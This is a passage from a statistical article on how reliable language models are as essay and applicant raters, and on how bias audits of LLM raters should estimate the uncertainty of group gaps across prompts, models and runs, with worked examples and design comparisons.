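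Sunkavalli chose the essays to cover the range of human scores, and notes that a different sample would change the share due to the essays. The main experiment used only one rubric wording per language, so it has no component for wording. Each model's reaction to that wording therefore counts as a trait of the model.

The models' largest error was in severity. Compared with the human scores, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points too generous on average and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh, a spread of 219 points. All twelve models still had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56, because a constant offset does not affect a correlation. On the English essays, the models' average scores were spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1 percent. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, since the scores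 of eleven raters will spread further than those of two. By that measure, the models varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

Offsets this large change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed on the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. When Sunkavalli estimated the model's offset from 100 essays with human scores and corrected for it, that share fell to 10 percent. But another 16 percent of essays then passed under the model despite failing on the human scores, because the correction doesn't remove disagreements over individual essays.

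Severity also differed between versions of the same model, and it changed when a model gave one overall score instead of five separate scores for the same essays. Switching to one overall score shifted severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model.

To check the effect of wording, Sunkavalli had eleven models score some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric and compared the order of the models from most lenient to most severe. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was .89 in Portuguese and .56 in English, against a threshold of .8 set in advance. About 3 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 in English. The English result may be partly due to many of the models being similarly severe. On the first set of English essays, nine of the eleven lay within 7 percent of the scale of each other, so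 even a small shift could reorder them. With only one paraphrase per language, the effects of the language, the rubric and the quality of the paraphrase can't be separated.

### Run noise and the temperature setting

Sunkavalli also scored a sample of the essays at temperature 0. Depending on the model, between 38 and 100 percent of the run variance came from using a temperature of 0.7. Lowering the temperature barely changed severity, the largest error; the models' average moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

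Temperature 0 should in principle make a model give the same answer every time, but it doesn't always. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide which of two models had answered better on 500 questions, then repeated the run with the same instruction and model version at temperature 0. The win, tie or loss changed on 21.2 percent of the questions, yet the overall score moved by only about one point. When Yorke asked for the verdict without any reasoning and dropped several other instructions, outcomes changed on a further 28.2 percent of the questions and the overall score fell by 4.09 points. Because a bias audit depends mostly on averages, it can tolerate a good deal of random change in individual verdicts, but systematic change is dangerous.

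Disagreement between models also exceeds run noise in *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public administration. The standard deviation of scores for the same item ranges from .043 to .054 across ten runs of one model, depending on what is being scored, and from .100 to .221 across three different models. The standard deviation across models is thus two to four times as large as across runs, and the variance is roughly 5 to 17 times as large.

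### Models compared with trained examiners

Human raters are not perfectly reliable either. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven models with two experienced examiners on tasks from AP Chinese, an American exam that can earn high-school students college credit. Thirty students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. The models, which ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the official scoring guidelines and sample answers with scores.

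With two tasks of each kind and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for the examiners and .71 for the models, because their variance components differed.

| Component | Examiners, stories | Examiners, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .286 | .504 | .345 | .345 |
| Rater severity | .091 | .096 | .036 | .000 |
| Rater × task | .000 | .004 | .070 | .188 |
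| Student × task | .093 | .297 | .130 | .433 |
| Student × rater | .059 | .054 | .094 | .021 |
| Student × task × rater, plus unexplained error | .068 | .088 | .311 | .396 |

The examiners differed more than the models in overall severity, but each examiner was about equally harsh on every task, and they mostly agreed on which texts were better. The models' severity changed from task to task, and their disagreements about individual texts, in the last row, were more than four times as large as the examiners'. Because the analysis uses one score per model and text, that row mixes real disagreement with run noise.

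Agreement between raters again overstates reliability. For emails, the expected correlation between two models marking the same task was .65. When the choice of task was also counted as error, the coefficient for one model marking one email fell to .29. The examiners' figure fell from .85 to .54. Few bias audits would detect this problem in their own scores, because they score each candidate on a single résumé or essay.

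Song and colleagues found that the models differed little in overall severity, whereas Sunkavalli found large differences. This may be because Song's models were given sample answers showing what a 3 or a 5 looks like, while Sunkavalli's had only a rubric, but neither study tested this. With only thirty students and two examiners, the component estimates are also imprecise, and all seven models are now at least two generations old. The comparison more strongly supports the claim that models and people make different kinds of errors than the claim that examiners are still more reliable.

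### How much comes from the wording

Neither of these studies varied the instruction enough to estimate how much of the variance it explains. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) covers several models and several prompting strategies, which differ more than paraphrases do. The model accounts for 8.7 percent of the variance in scores, the strategy for 1.2 percent, and the interaction between them for 5.6 percent. For example, Gemma 27B gave much lower scores than the other models when the prompt was "zero-shot" (contained no worked examples), but its scores were in the normal range under the other strategies. An auditor who used only the zero-shot prompt would have concluded that Gemma is a harsh rater.

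In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the prompt design and rating scale across ten reasoning models. Model choice was again the largest source of variance.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had sixteen models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under three prompting strategies. They calculated each rating's error as its squared difference from a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, then divided the variance in these errors, rather than in the ratings, among its sources. The model accounted for 7 percent of the variance, the prompt for 2 percent, and their interaction for 2 percent.

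Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the model or the prompt is a weak remedy. They may well be right, but those small shares don't show that prompts are harmless. With only three strategies, the 95 percent interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58 percent. One of the three also added details from the rubric, so it is arguably a different instrument and not just another wording. The larger components are interactions with the transcript. Errors specific to a combination of model, prompt and transcript account for 14 percent, and errors specific to a combination of model, transcript and rating criterion account for another 19 percent.

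Subasic and colleagues found that their models agreed with themselves far less once the wording of the instruction changed. This seems to conflict with the results above, largely because the figures measure different things. The shares of 1 or 2 percent measure whether a prompt raises or lowers scores on average. Agreement between wordings also falls when a prompt raises the scores of some items and lowers those of others, even if the average stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues support this explanation with a test that subtracts each rater's disagreement with itself on an identical prompt. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, but the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two. Larger models in the same family were no more stable than smaller ones.

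The second kind of effect matters for a bias audit. A prompt that doesn't change the average score could still raise some applicants' scores and lower others', so auditors need to test whether these shifts differ by race or gender.

### What other reliability statistics show and miss

Most studies of language-model raters report simpler statistics. Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure how often sources give the same score, the last two after allowing for chance. They are familiar and easy to compute, but they deal with only one facet at a time. They also don't separate the causes of disagreement, so kappa between two models could be low because one scores more harshly, because they rank items differently or because their scores are noisy.

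Many-facet Rasch models come from the same tradition of human examining as generalizability theory, and separate severity from quality directly. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to people and language models that rated the same kind of text summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The left side is the log odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores. The odds rise with the quality of the summary (θ) and fall with the severity of the rater (ρ), the difficulty of the criterion (δ) and the height of the step between the two scores (τ). Once an auditor has estimated each rater's severity, they can adjust the scores for it and identify individual prompts or models that give unusual scores. Generalizability theory can't do that, because it estimates only how much raters vary, not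 which ones cause the variation. Kishore therefore recommends using the two methods together.

Rasch models rest on strong assumptions. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that they require invariance, meaning the scale must work the same way whoever does the rating and whatever they rate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes newer versions that allow some raters to be more consistent than others. The basic equation has no term for a language model that is harsh on one essay and lenient on the next, and this kind of variation made up 14.3 percent of the variance in Sunkavalli's data. The Rasch model fitted those data badly, apparently because each language model's five scores for an essay were too similar. Sunkavalli used the Rasch model only to describe the data and checked every conclusion about severity against simple averages.

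Item response theory, which includes Rasch models, can also describe the prompts. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) altered prompts slightly with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. They gave each version its own thresholds between scores and its own discrimination, meaning how sharply the scores rise with quality. They calculated two figures for each of seven models. The first is the share of variance in the estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and the second is how much the results vary between versions of the prompt, with .10 as the acceptable limit. When the models rated images, the first figure was a reassuring .80 to .96, but the second ranged from .16 to 1.32, so every model exceeded the limit for sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

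Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability below .7 as a sign that a model is incapable of judging. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that reliability also depends on how much the items differ from each other. In its main example, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against checklists of ten points. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a classical measure of how consistently the points on a test rank people, was .5223 for the model's marks and .5231 for the correct marks, which contain no errors. In simulations that held the model's error rate at 4.72 percent, the coefficient ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how varied the answers were.

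Generalizability coefficients have the same weakness. If the texts in Kishore's simulation had half as much variance in quality and every error stayed the same, the coefficient for a single call would drop from .74 to .59. Profiles in bias audits are often alike, especially when researchers write them from a template, so a low coefficient may reflect the similarity of the profiles more than the rater's unreliability. An auditor should therefore publish the variance components in scale units next to any coefficient, along with the spread of the profiles.

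## Calculating the uncertainty of a difference between groups

A bias audit compares each profile with itself under another name, so much of the variation in a rater's scores has no effect on the gap between groups. The remaining variation can still make the gap far less certain than its published interval indicates. To measure this uncertainty, an auditor has to estimate the variance components again for the differences between paired scores.

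### Subtracting one score from the other

Suppose a model gives a nursing application an average of 3.6 with a White name and 3.5 with a Black name. A second wording of the instruction lowers both scores by half a point, to 3.1 and 3.0, so the gap is still 0.1. A third wording leaves the score with the White name at 3.6 but lowers the score with the Black name to 3.2, so the gap grows to 0.4.

| Source of variation | What happens to it in the difference |
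|---|---|
| Quality of the profile | Cancels |
| Severity of the prompt or the model | Cancels |
| A prompt or model that suits certain profiles, whatever the name | Cancels |
| A name that matters more on some profiles | Remains, as gap-by-profile variance |
| A name that matters more under some prompts | Remains, as gap-by-prompt variance |
| A name that matters more to some models | Remains, as gap-by-model variance |
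| Random differences between runs | Remain, with twice the variance |

For profile *p*, prompt *q*, model *m* and run *r*, the difference between the two scores is

$$D_{pqmr} = \gamma + \gamma_p + \gamma_q + \gamma_m + \gamma_{pq} + \gamma_{pm} + \gamma_{qm} + \gamma_{pqm} + \varepsilon_{pqmr}$$

γ is the average gap across the universe of admissible conditions, and the other γ terms are deviations from it. For example, $\gamma_q$ is how much the gap under prompt *q* differs from the average. The last term, ε, is the noise in one call minus the noise in the other. If the two calls are independent, its variance is twice the noise variance of a single call.

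Severity cancels exactly only if scores can still rise or fall. When a very lenient prompt gives almost everyone a 5, a name can't raise those scores any further, so severity can affect the gap.

Name effects don't cancel either, because the two versions use different names. If some Black names receive lower scores than others, the gap depends on which names the auditor picked. The variance of the gap then needs one more term for each group, equal to the variance between names in that group divided by the number of names in it. These terms can be very small. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge job applications, credit files and emergency cases under 40 names. The standard deviation between names was only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome. With ten names for each race, that adds about 0.002 to the standard error of a racial gap. The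 rest of this section leaves these terms out.

### The variance of the average gap

The auditor averages the differences over $n_p$ profiles, $n_q$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs. Brennan's rule for D studies still applies, so the auditor divides each variance component by the number of conditions of every facet in its subscript. Profiles are now one of the facets. In a study of scores, differences between profiles were what the auditor wanted to measure, but here they are a source of error, because another set of profiles would give a slightly different gap. If every facet is random,

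$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_q}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_p n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_p n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_p n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_p n_q n_m n_r}$$

Each σ² is now a component of the difference, not of the score, so $\sigma^2_q$ is the gap-by-prompt variance.

The gap-by-prompt term is divided only by the number of prompts, so adding profiles or runs does not reduce it. If one prompt widens the gap by 0.06 points, the average gap under that prompt is expected to be 0.06 points wider whether the auditor scores ten profiles or ten thousand, because every pair contains the same deviation. Likewise, the gap-by-model term is divided only by the number of models.

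If the claim concerns one named model, the model is fixed and the formula shortens to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_q}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_p n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_p n_q n_r}$$

The full standard error is the square root of the whole expression. The naive standard error leaves out the second term, as does an ordinary analysis of a one-prompt audit.

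### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor tests one fixed model on 2,000 pairs, with one prompt and one run of each version, and finds a gap of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. The auditor knows the variance components of the paired difference from an earlier pilot with many prompts.

| Component of the difference | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
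| Gap by profile | 0.04 | 2,000 | 0.00002 |
| Gap by prompt | 0.0036 | 1 | 0.0036 |
| Gap by profile and prompt | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.00001 |
| Run noise | 0.20 | 2,000 | 0.0001 |

An auditor without the pilot would see only the spread of the 2,000 differences, which has a variance of 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.26. The naive standard error is the square root of 0.26 / 2,000, or 0.011. This puts the gap 8.8 standard errors from zero (z = 8.8), with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.12. Adding the gap-by-prompt term raises the standard error to 0.061, which lowers z to 1.6 and widens the interval to between −0.02 and 0.22.

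Gap-by-prompt variance is the smallest of the four components, but it accounts for about 97 percent of the variance of the average gap, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

| Design, always with one prompt | Naive standard error | Naive z | Full standard error | Full z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pairs, one run | 0.0114 | 8.8 | 0.0611 | 1.64 |
| 2,000 pairs, five runs | 0.0071 | 14.1 | 0.0604 | 1.66 |
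| 20,000 pairs, one run | 0.0036 | 27.7 | 0.0601 | 1.66 |

The extra calls make the result look much stronger but give the auditor almost no new information about the gap under other wordings. Using those calls to test additional prompts would be more useful.

If many auditors repeated the 2,000-pair study, each with a different admissible prompt, only about 29 percent of their naive 95 percent intervals would contain the true average gap. With 100 pairs each, about 80 percent would. The larger study does worse because its interval narrows around the gap for one prompt, which can differ from the average across prompts. Messing found this pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, although the target there was an average score rather than a group gap. Intervals based on one model and one prompt were reasonably accurate with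 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78 percent of the time. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, naive standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

If the average gap across prompts were exactly zero and the components stayed the same, about 71 percent of the 2,000-pair audits would still report a statistically significant gap, with half of those favouring each group. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* describes the same mechanism in psychology. Experimenters who each test their own small set of words or pictures can get strong effects in opposite directions, producing a literature of "mixed results" in which every study looks sound. This could partly explain why published bias audits disagree, though they also differ in models and cues.

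### Reliable scores and reliable gaps

The generalizability coefficient for the scores could be high even though the gap varies across prompts, so the auditor could not have relied on it to detect the problem. Suppose the scores in the example vary as much as those in Kishore's simulation, with a total variance of 1.614. A prompt that widens the gap by 0.06 moves the score of each version of the profile about 0.03 further from the midpoint between them. Gap-by-prompt variation therefore adds only 0.0009 to the variance of the scores, less than 0.1% of the total, which is too little to affect a coefficient reported to two decimals. The coefficient is high mainly because profiles differ in quality, and those differences cancel when one version's score is subtracted from the other's.

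Unreliable scores can also yield a precise estimate of the gap. Another invented rater has run noise with a variance of 1.0, while real differences between profiles have a variance of 0.25. The generalizability coefficient of a single call is .20, which is too low for choosing between two applicants. But if the name has the same effect on every profile and under every prompt, the gap estimated from 20,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.01. Differences in severity between prompts would make the scores even less dependable without affecting the gap.

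The standard error of the gap, in scale points, is a more useful measure of its uncertainty than a reliability coefficient. The coefficient would usually mislead, because it measures how well an audit distinguishes profiles with large gaps from profiles with small ones. If a name lowered every applicant's score by exactly 0.1 points, all profiles would have the same gap, and the coefficient would be zero however precisely the auditor had measured the penalty.

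### Random slopes for group

An auditor with several prompts can estimate the gap and its components together by adding group to the mixed model. For one fixed model and several runs, the command in R is

```
lmer(score ~ group + (1 + group | profile) + (1 + group | prompt)
     + (1 + group | profile:prompt))
```

with group coded as −½ for one version and +½ for the other. The coefficient on group is then the average gap. In the brackets, the 1 gives each prompt its own severity, which statisticians call a random intercept. The word group gives each prompt its own gap, called a random slope. The variance of the slopes across prompts is the gap-by-prompt variance.

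The slopes are easy to leave out. With only `(1 | prompt)`, the model allows some prompts to be harsher than others but assumes that the gap is the same under all of them. An audit could then include ten prompts and still report an interval close to the naive one. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, warns that leaving out slopes that vary produces too many false positives.

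In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, an early audit of language models, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, about people whose stated age, race and gender varied. They used random slopes, which gave each kind of decision its own gap for each demographic variable, so the intervals allow for the choice of decisions. They tested the style of the question separately, for example by rewriting the questions as bulleted lists or in the first person, and found that the pattern of discrimination was stable. The intervals therefore don't include the variation between styles.

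They also checked a method that needs no special software, which calculates the gap within each decision question and gets the standard error from the spread of those gaps. The results were very similar. An auditor can do the same with prompts by calculating one gap per prompt and dividing the standard deviation of those gaps by the square root of the number of prompts. When all the prompts use the same profiles, this leaves out the gap-by-profile term, but that term is tiny with thousands of profiles.

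Vohra and Ravikiran mostly used random intercepts, then tried random slopes as a check. The estimated gap did not change for ratings and changed by −0.004 standard deviations for rankings. This is only mildly reassuring, because in a balanced design random slopes change the width of the interval but barely affect the estimate.

Repeated runs are useful here only for separating the profile-by-prompt component from run noise. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, points out that with a single observation in each cell, variation in slopes can't be distinguished from random error, so an audit with one run per version can't separate the two. The standard error doesn't require separating them, because with one run both are divided by the number of profiles times the number of prompts. The auditor can drop the last term from the command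 and let the residual absorb it.

### Audits with few prompts or models

Gap-by-prompt variance is hard to estimate from three or four prompts, for the same reasons that the variance of prompt severity is. An interval based on so few prompts should use the *t* distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the variance estimate. With four prompts, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. If the auditor in the example had scored all 2,000 pairs under four prompts, the standard error would have been about 0.031. A multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from 0.04 to 0.16, but 3.18 gives one from 0.002 to 0.198, which barely excludes zero.

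The estimated variance can also be exactly zero. The usual calculation subtracts the noise expected in each prompt's average from the spread between those averages, and analysts replace a negative result with zero. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports such zeros for two of five models when estimating the variation between repeated answers to the same task. It reasonably interprets them as a sign that this variation is negligible compared with the remaining noise, but they do not show that the true variance is zero. In the worked example, an audit with four prompts and only 100 profiles would estimate the gap-by-prompt variance at zero nearly a quarter of the time, although the true value is 0.0036.

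The same caution applies to differences between models. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that the hiring gap varied across their five models with a standard deviation of 0.02 for ratings and 0.00 for rankings, in units of the outcome's standard deviation. But the interval for one model's ranking gap runs from −0.25 to +0.32, so models with quite different gaps could easily have produced the estimate of zero.

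Mixed models with many random slopes sometimes fail to fit, and the failures aren't always obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran first analysed an additional set of rankings with a hierarchical model. It attributed much of the variance to individual names, whose effects it could hardly separate from those of race, and its interval was five times as wide as the original despite four times as much data. They replaced it with a simpler regression whose standard errors allow for dependence within each set of applications that a model ranked together. The new interval narrowed as the data grew, as it should. However, these standard errors cover only the uncertainty from sampling new sets of applications, not the variation between wordings, so a model that fits without problems may support only a narrower conclusion.

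An auditor whose model won't fit should first remove the slopes for facets that have little effect on the standard error, and remove the slope for prompt last. *The generalizability crisis* and *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* both explain why researchers are tempted to do the opposite. Most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, but many accept one that uses equally few pictures, because they are used to treating only people as a sample. Auditors are prone to the same mistake because audits have many profiles and few prompts.

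With only two or three prompts, it is usually better to report the gap under each one and treat the prompts as fixed. Kishore also suggests Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with an explicit assumption about how large the variance is likely to be. With so few prompts, that assumption will largely determine the interval, so the auditor should show the result under several different assumptions.

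### Yes-or-no answers and ties

When the rater answers yes or no, each difference is −1, 0 or +1. If *b* of *n* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other, the gap is (*b* − *c*) / *n* and the variance of a single difference is (*b* + *c*) / *n* minus the square of the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo in the audit by Gao and colleagues, *b* is 953, *c* is 443 and *n* is 24,024. The naive standard error is therefore 0.155 percentage points, and the interval is about 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, which agrees with their bootstrap.

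Gao and colleagues also use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers and asks whether they split evenly:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186$$

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. But like the bootstrap, the test treats the prompt as fixed, so a χ² of 186 does not show whether the difference would hold under other wordings.

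When the difference between groups is measured in percentage points, a prompt's severity no longer cancels completely. Suppose a White name multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.22 under every prompt. If the model accepts 50 percent of applicants with Black names under a lenient prompt, it accepts 55 percent of those with White names, a gap of five percentage points. If it accepts 5 percent of applicants with Black names under a strict prompt, it accepts about 6 percent of those with White names, a gap of only one point. The gap depends heavily on the prompt, although the preference behind it hasn't changed.

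The usual solution is a generalized linear mixed model, which models the log odds of a yes and allows the same random slopes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses such models for AI evaluations in general. An auditor should still convert the result to percentage points at the employer's acceptance rate, because the percentage-point difference determines how many applicants lose an interview.

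Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 assigned to yes, which preserves information that a yes-or-no answer loses. This measure captures a shift from 60 to 65 percent, even though the most likely answer is yes in both cases. They report gaps in log odds, where a gap of 1.0 would raise a 50 percent chance to 73 percent. Not every provider gives access to these probabilities.

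The average difference should include ties, which are pairs where both names received the same answer. With ties included, the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is only about two percentage points. Leaving them out makes the bias look much larger, because 68 percent of the pairs with different answers favoured the White name.

The formula for the standard error is misleading when every comparison is a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, a hobby or a neighbourhood, and allowed equal ranks. The models tied all four every time. Every difference is then zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would seem to prove fairness perfectly. Vohra and Ravikiran sensibly treat these rankings as providing no estimate, because anyone told that equal ranks are acceptable would tie four identical texts. They took their ranking results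 from sets of applications that differed in quality.

### What temperature 0 hides

Many audits set the temperature to 0 to avoid run noise. In the worked example, removing all run noise would cut the naive standard error from 0.011 to 0.005 and raise the naive *z* from 8.8 to 18.3. The full standard error would stay at 0.060, because the gap between groups can still change from one prompt to another even if the rater gives the same ratings every time it runs on a given prompt.

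As Messing notes, setting the temperature to 0 only hides the uncertainty behind the run noise. An applicant with a 51 percent chance of a yes gets a yes on every run, and one with a 49 percent chance never does. If changing the name moves an applicant's chance from 51 to 49 percent, the auditor will see the decision change from yes to no, however often they repeat the call. This looks like a stable effect on that profile, when at a higher temperature it would have been noise between runs.

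Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even at temperature 0, two of their five models ran on services that added randomness they could not control, and that their intervals do not account separately for variation between runs. This omission is probably minor, since ordinary variation between runs widens the intervals anyway.

### The tipping point of a one-prompt study

Most published audits used one prompt, so nobody can calculate their full standard errors. But we can calculate the tipping point, which is how much the gap would have to vary between prompts for the result to become indistinguishable from zero.

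Yarkoni did something similar with an experiment on eyewitness memory. More than 2,000 participants at 31 sites watched the same video of a crime, and those who described the culprit were worse at recognizing him later. With only one video, the data could not show how much the effect would change with another. Yarkoni added an assumed variance for the choice of video and increased it step by step. At 0.05, which is less than the variance between sites showing the same video (0.075), the interval for the effect already included zero.

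For an audit, let $\bar D$ be the reported gap and SE its naive standard error. The full interval just touches zero when the gap equals 1.96 full standard errors:

$$|\bar D| = 1.96\sqrt{SE^2 + \sigma^2_q}$$

Solving for the standard deviation of the gap between prompts gives the tipping point:

$$\sigma_q^{*} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{|\bar D|}{1.96}\right)^2 - SE^2}$$

In the worked example, the tipping point is the square root of (0.10 / 1.96)² − 0.00013, or 0.050 points. The true standard deviation was 0.060, which is above the tipping point, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the naive interval already includes zero, the expression under the root is negative and there is no tipping point.

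As the number of profiles grows, SE shrinks towards zero and the tipping point approaches 51 percent of the gap. So a one-prompt study of any size can tolerate a standard deviation between prompts of at most about half its reported gap. If gaps under different prompts follow a normal distribution around the reported gap, with a standard deviation at this limit, about one prompt in forty reverses the direction of the gap.

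Whether a tipping point is high or low depends on how much gaps usually vary between prompts, which has to be estimated from audits that used several prompts on similar tasks. Few such audits exist, and their estimates are imprecise. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran compared their original rating instruction with two paraphrases in hiring. The gap between Black and White names changed by only 0.01 and 0.02 points, but the intervals for those changes extend to 0.07 and 0.08.

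The formula also works for a study with only one model or one set of surrounding details. If several facets had a single level each, the tipping point applies to their combined standard deviation, so the more the gap varies between models, the less variation between prompts the finding can tolerate. To test whether the gap would still exceed some practical margin, the auditor subtracts the margin from $|\bar D|$ before dividing by 1.96. The calculation assumes that the prompt was an ordinary member of the universe. If the researchers tried several prompts and published the one with the largest gap, the tipping point is too high.

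### Three ways for a gap to survive

When people say that a bias finding survives a change of prompt or model, they may mean that it keeps the same direction, remains statistically distinguishable from zero, or remains large enough to matter. A finding can meet one of these criteria but not another.

A gap keeps its sign if no tested condition produces a clear gap in the opposite direction. Tonneau and colleagues found that the gap in legal advice kept its sign with Llama 3.1 8B, which was less likely to give Black users a favourable answer whichever cue signalled their race, though the size of the gap varied. The sign changed with GPT-5.2, which favoured Black users with some cues and White users with others on identical requests.

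Agreement in sign is weak evidence when there are few conditions. Even if the average gap is zero, four prompts will all give gaps with the same sign one time in eight. Gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.23, for example, are all positive and average 0.10, but the interval, with the *t* multiplier for four prompts, runs from −0.05 to 0.25. Conversely, if 40 prompts have an average gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval lies well above zero, even though roughly one prompt in six reverses the gap. Such a gap is real on average, but an employer using a single prompt can't assume that their prompt will show it.

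The size of a bias and its consistency are separate in real models too. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice given to Indian users, measured how far answers for each group deviated from the average and how consistently the groups ranked across prompt settings. Claude Opus 4.7 had moderate gaps but the most consistent ranking. *RupeeBias* recommends reporting both figures.

For the second test, the interval must include variation from every facet that the claim treats as random. Researchers who test many gaps should also correct for the number of tests. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, and one or two of the intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no model were biased.

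The third test needs a margin, which the auditor should choose before seeing the results. A gap exceeds the margin if the gap's whole interval lies beyond it. An equivalence test shows that a gap is smaller than the margin, usually by requiring the 90 percent interval to lie entirely inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for ratings at 0.090 points, the size of a gap reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their own hiring gap was 0.047 points in favour of Black names, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The gap was distinguishable from zero before correction for multiple tests, and the equivalence test showed that it was also smaller than the margin, with an upper bound of 0.084. But a margin taken from an earlier finding only shows whether the new gap is as large as the old one. For an employer, a better margin would be the number of points it takes to change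 who gets an interview.

### Four verdicts

Each published gap can receive one of four verdicts for each facet.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust across the facets tested | The study used several levels of the facet, the gap keeps its sign, and an interval that includes variation across the facet excludes zero |
| Dependent on conditions | The gap reverses, or is present under some levels and absent under others, by more than sampling error can explain |
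| Not established | The interval includes zero, and the levels don't differ clearly enough to explain why |
| Untested | The study used only one level of the facet |

A robust gap can still be trivial, so its size has to be compared with a practical margin. A claim that the rater is fair needs its own evidence, namely a full interval that lies inside the margin, so a gap that is "not established" is not enough to support it. The fairness claim can receive the same four verdicts.

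A finding will often have different verdicts for different facets, such as robust across models but untested across prompts. An "untested" finding can still have a very small p-value, and the verdict should be reported with a tipping point where one exists. Without its pilot, the 2,000-pair audit in the worked example would be untested across prompts, with a tipping point of 0.050 points. The pilot changes that verdict to "not established".

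## Choosing how many profiles, prompts, models and runs to use

The auditor in the worked example used 4,000 calls to score 2,000 pairs and still couldn't tell whether the gap would hold under another wording of the prompt. With a D study, the auditor can find a better way to use 4,000 calls. They first run a small pilot that scores every profile under every prompt, and use it to estimate the variance components of the gap. They then enter those components into the variance formula with different numbers of profiles, prompts and runs, and compare the standard errors of designs that use the same number of calls.

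### Six designs with 4,000 calls

The designs below use one fixed model, one run of each version and the components from the worked example. In a crossed design, the model scores every profile under every prompt, while in a split design it scores each profile under only one.

| Design | Gap-by-profile term | Gap-by-prompt term | Other terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 2,000 profiles | 0.00002 | 0.00360 | 0.00011 | 0.061 |
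| Crossed: ten prompts, the same 200 profiles | 0.00020 | 0.00036 | 0.00011 | 0.026 |
| Crossed: forty prompts, the same 50 profiles | 0.00080 | 0.00009 | 0.00011 | 0.032 |
| Split: ten prompts, 200 new profiles for each | 0.00002 | 0.00036 | 0.00011 | 0.022 |
| Split: forty prompts, 50 new profiles for each | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.00011 | 0.015 |
| Split: 2,000 prompts, one profile for each | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.00011 | 0.011 |

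Moving from one prompt to ten cuts the standard error by more than half in both the split and crossed designs. The split design has a lower standard error because every pair uses a new profile. In a crossed design with a fixed budget, each extra prompt means fewer profiles, and beyond about 13 prompts, adding more raises the standard error. In this example, no crossed design with 2,000 pairs has a standard error below about 0.025.

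If the estimated gap is still 0.10, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15 with ten split prompts and from 0.07 to 0.13 with forty. In the last design, every pair has its own prompt, so the spread of the differences already includes the variation between prompts and the naive standard error is correct. But that design requires 2,000 paraphrases, which is more than anyone is likely to check.

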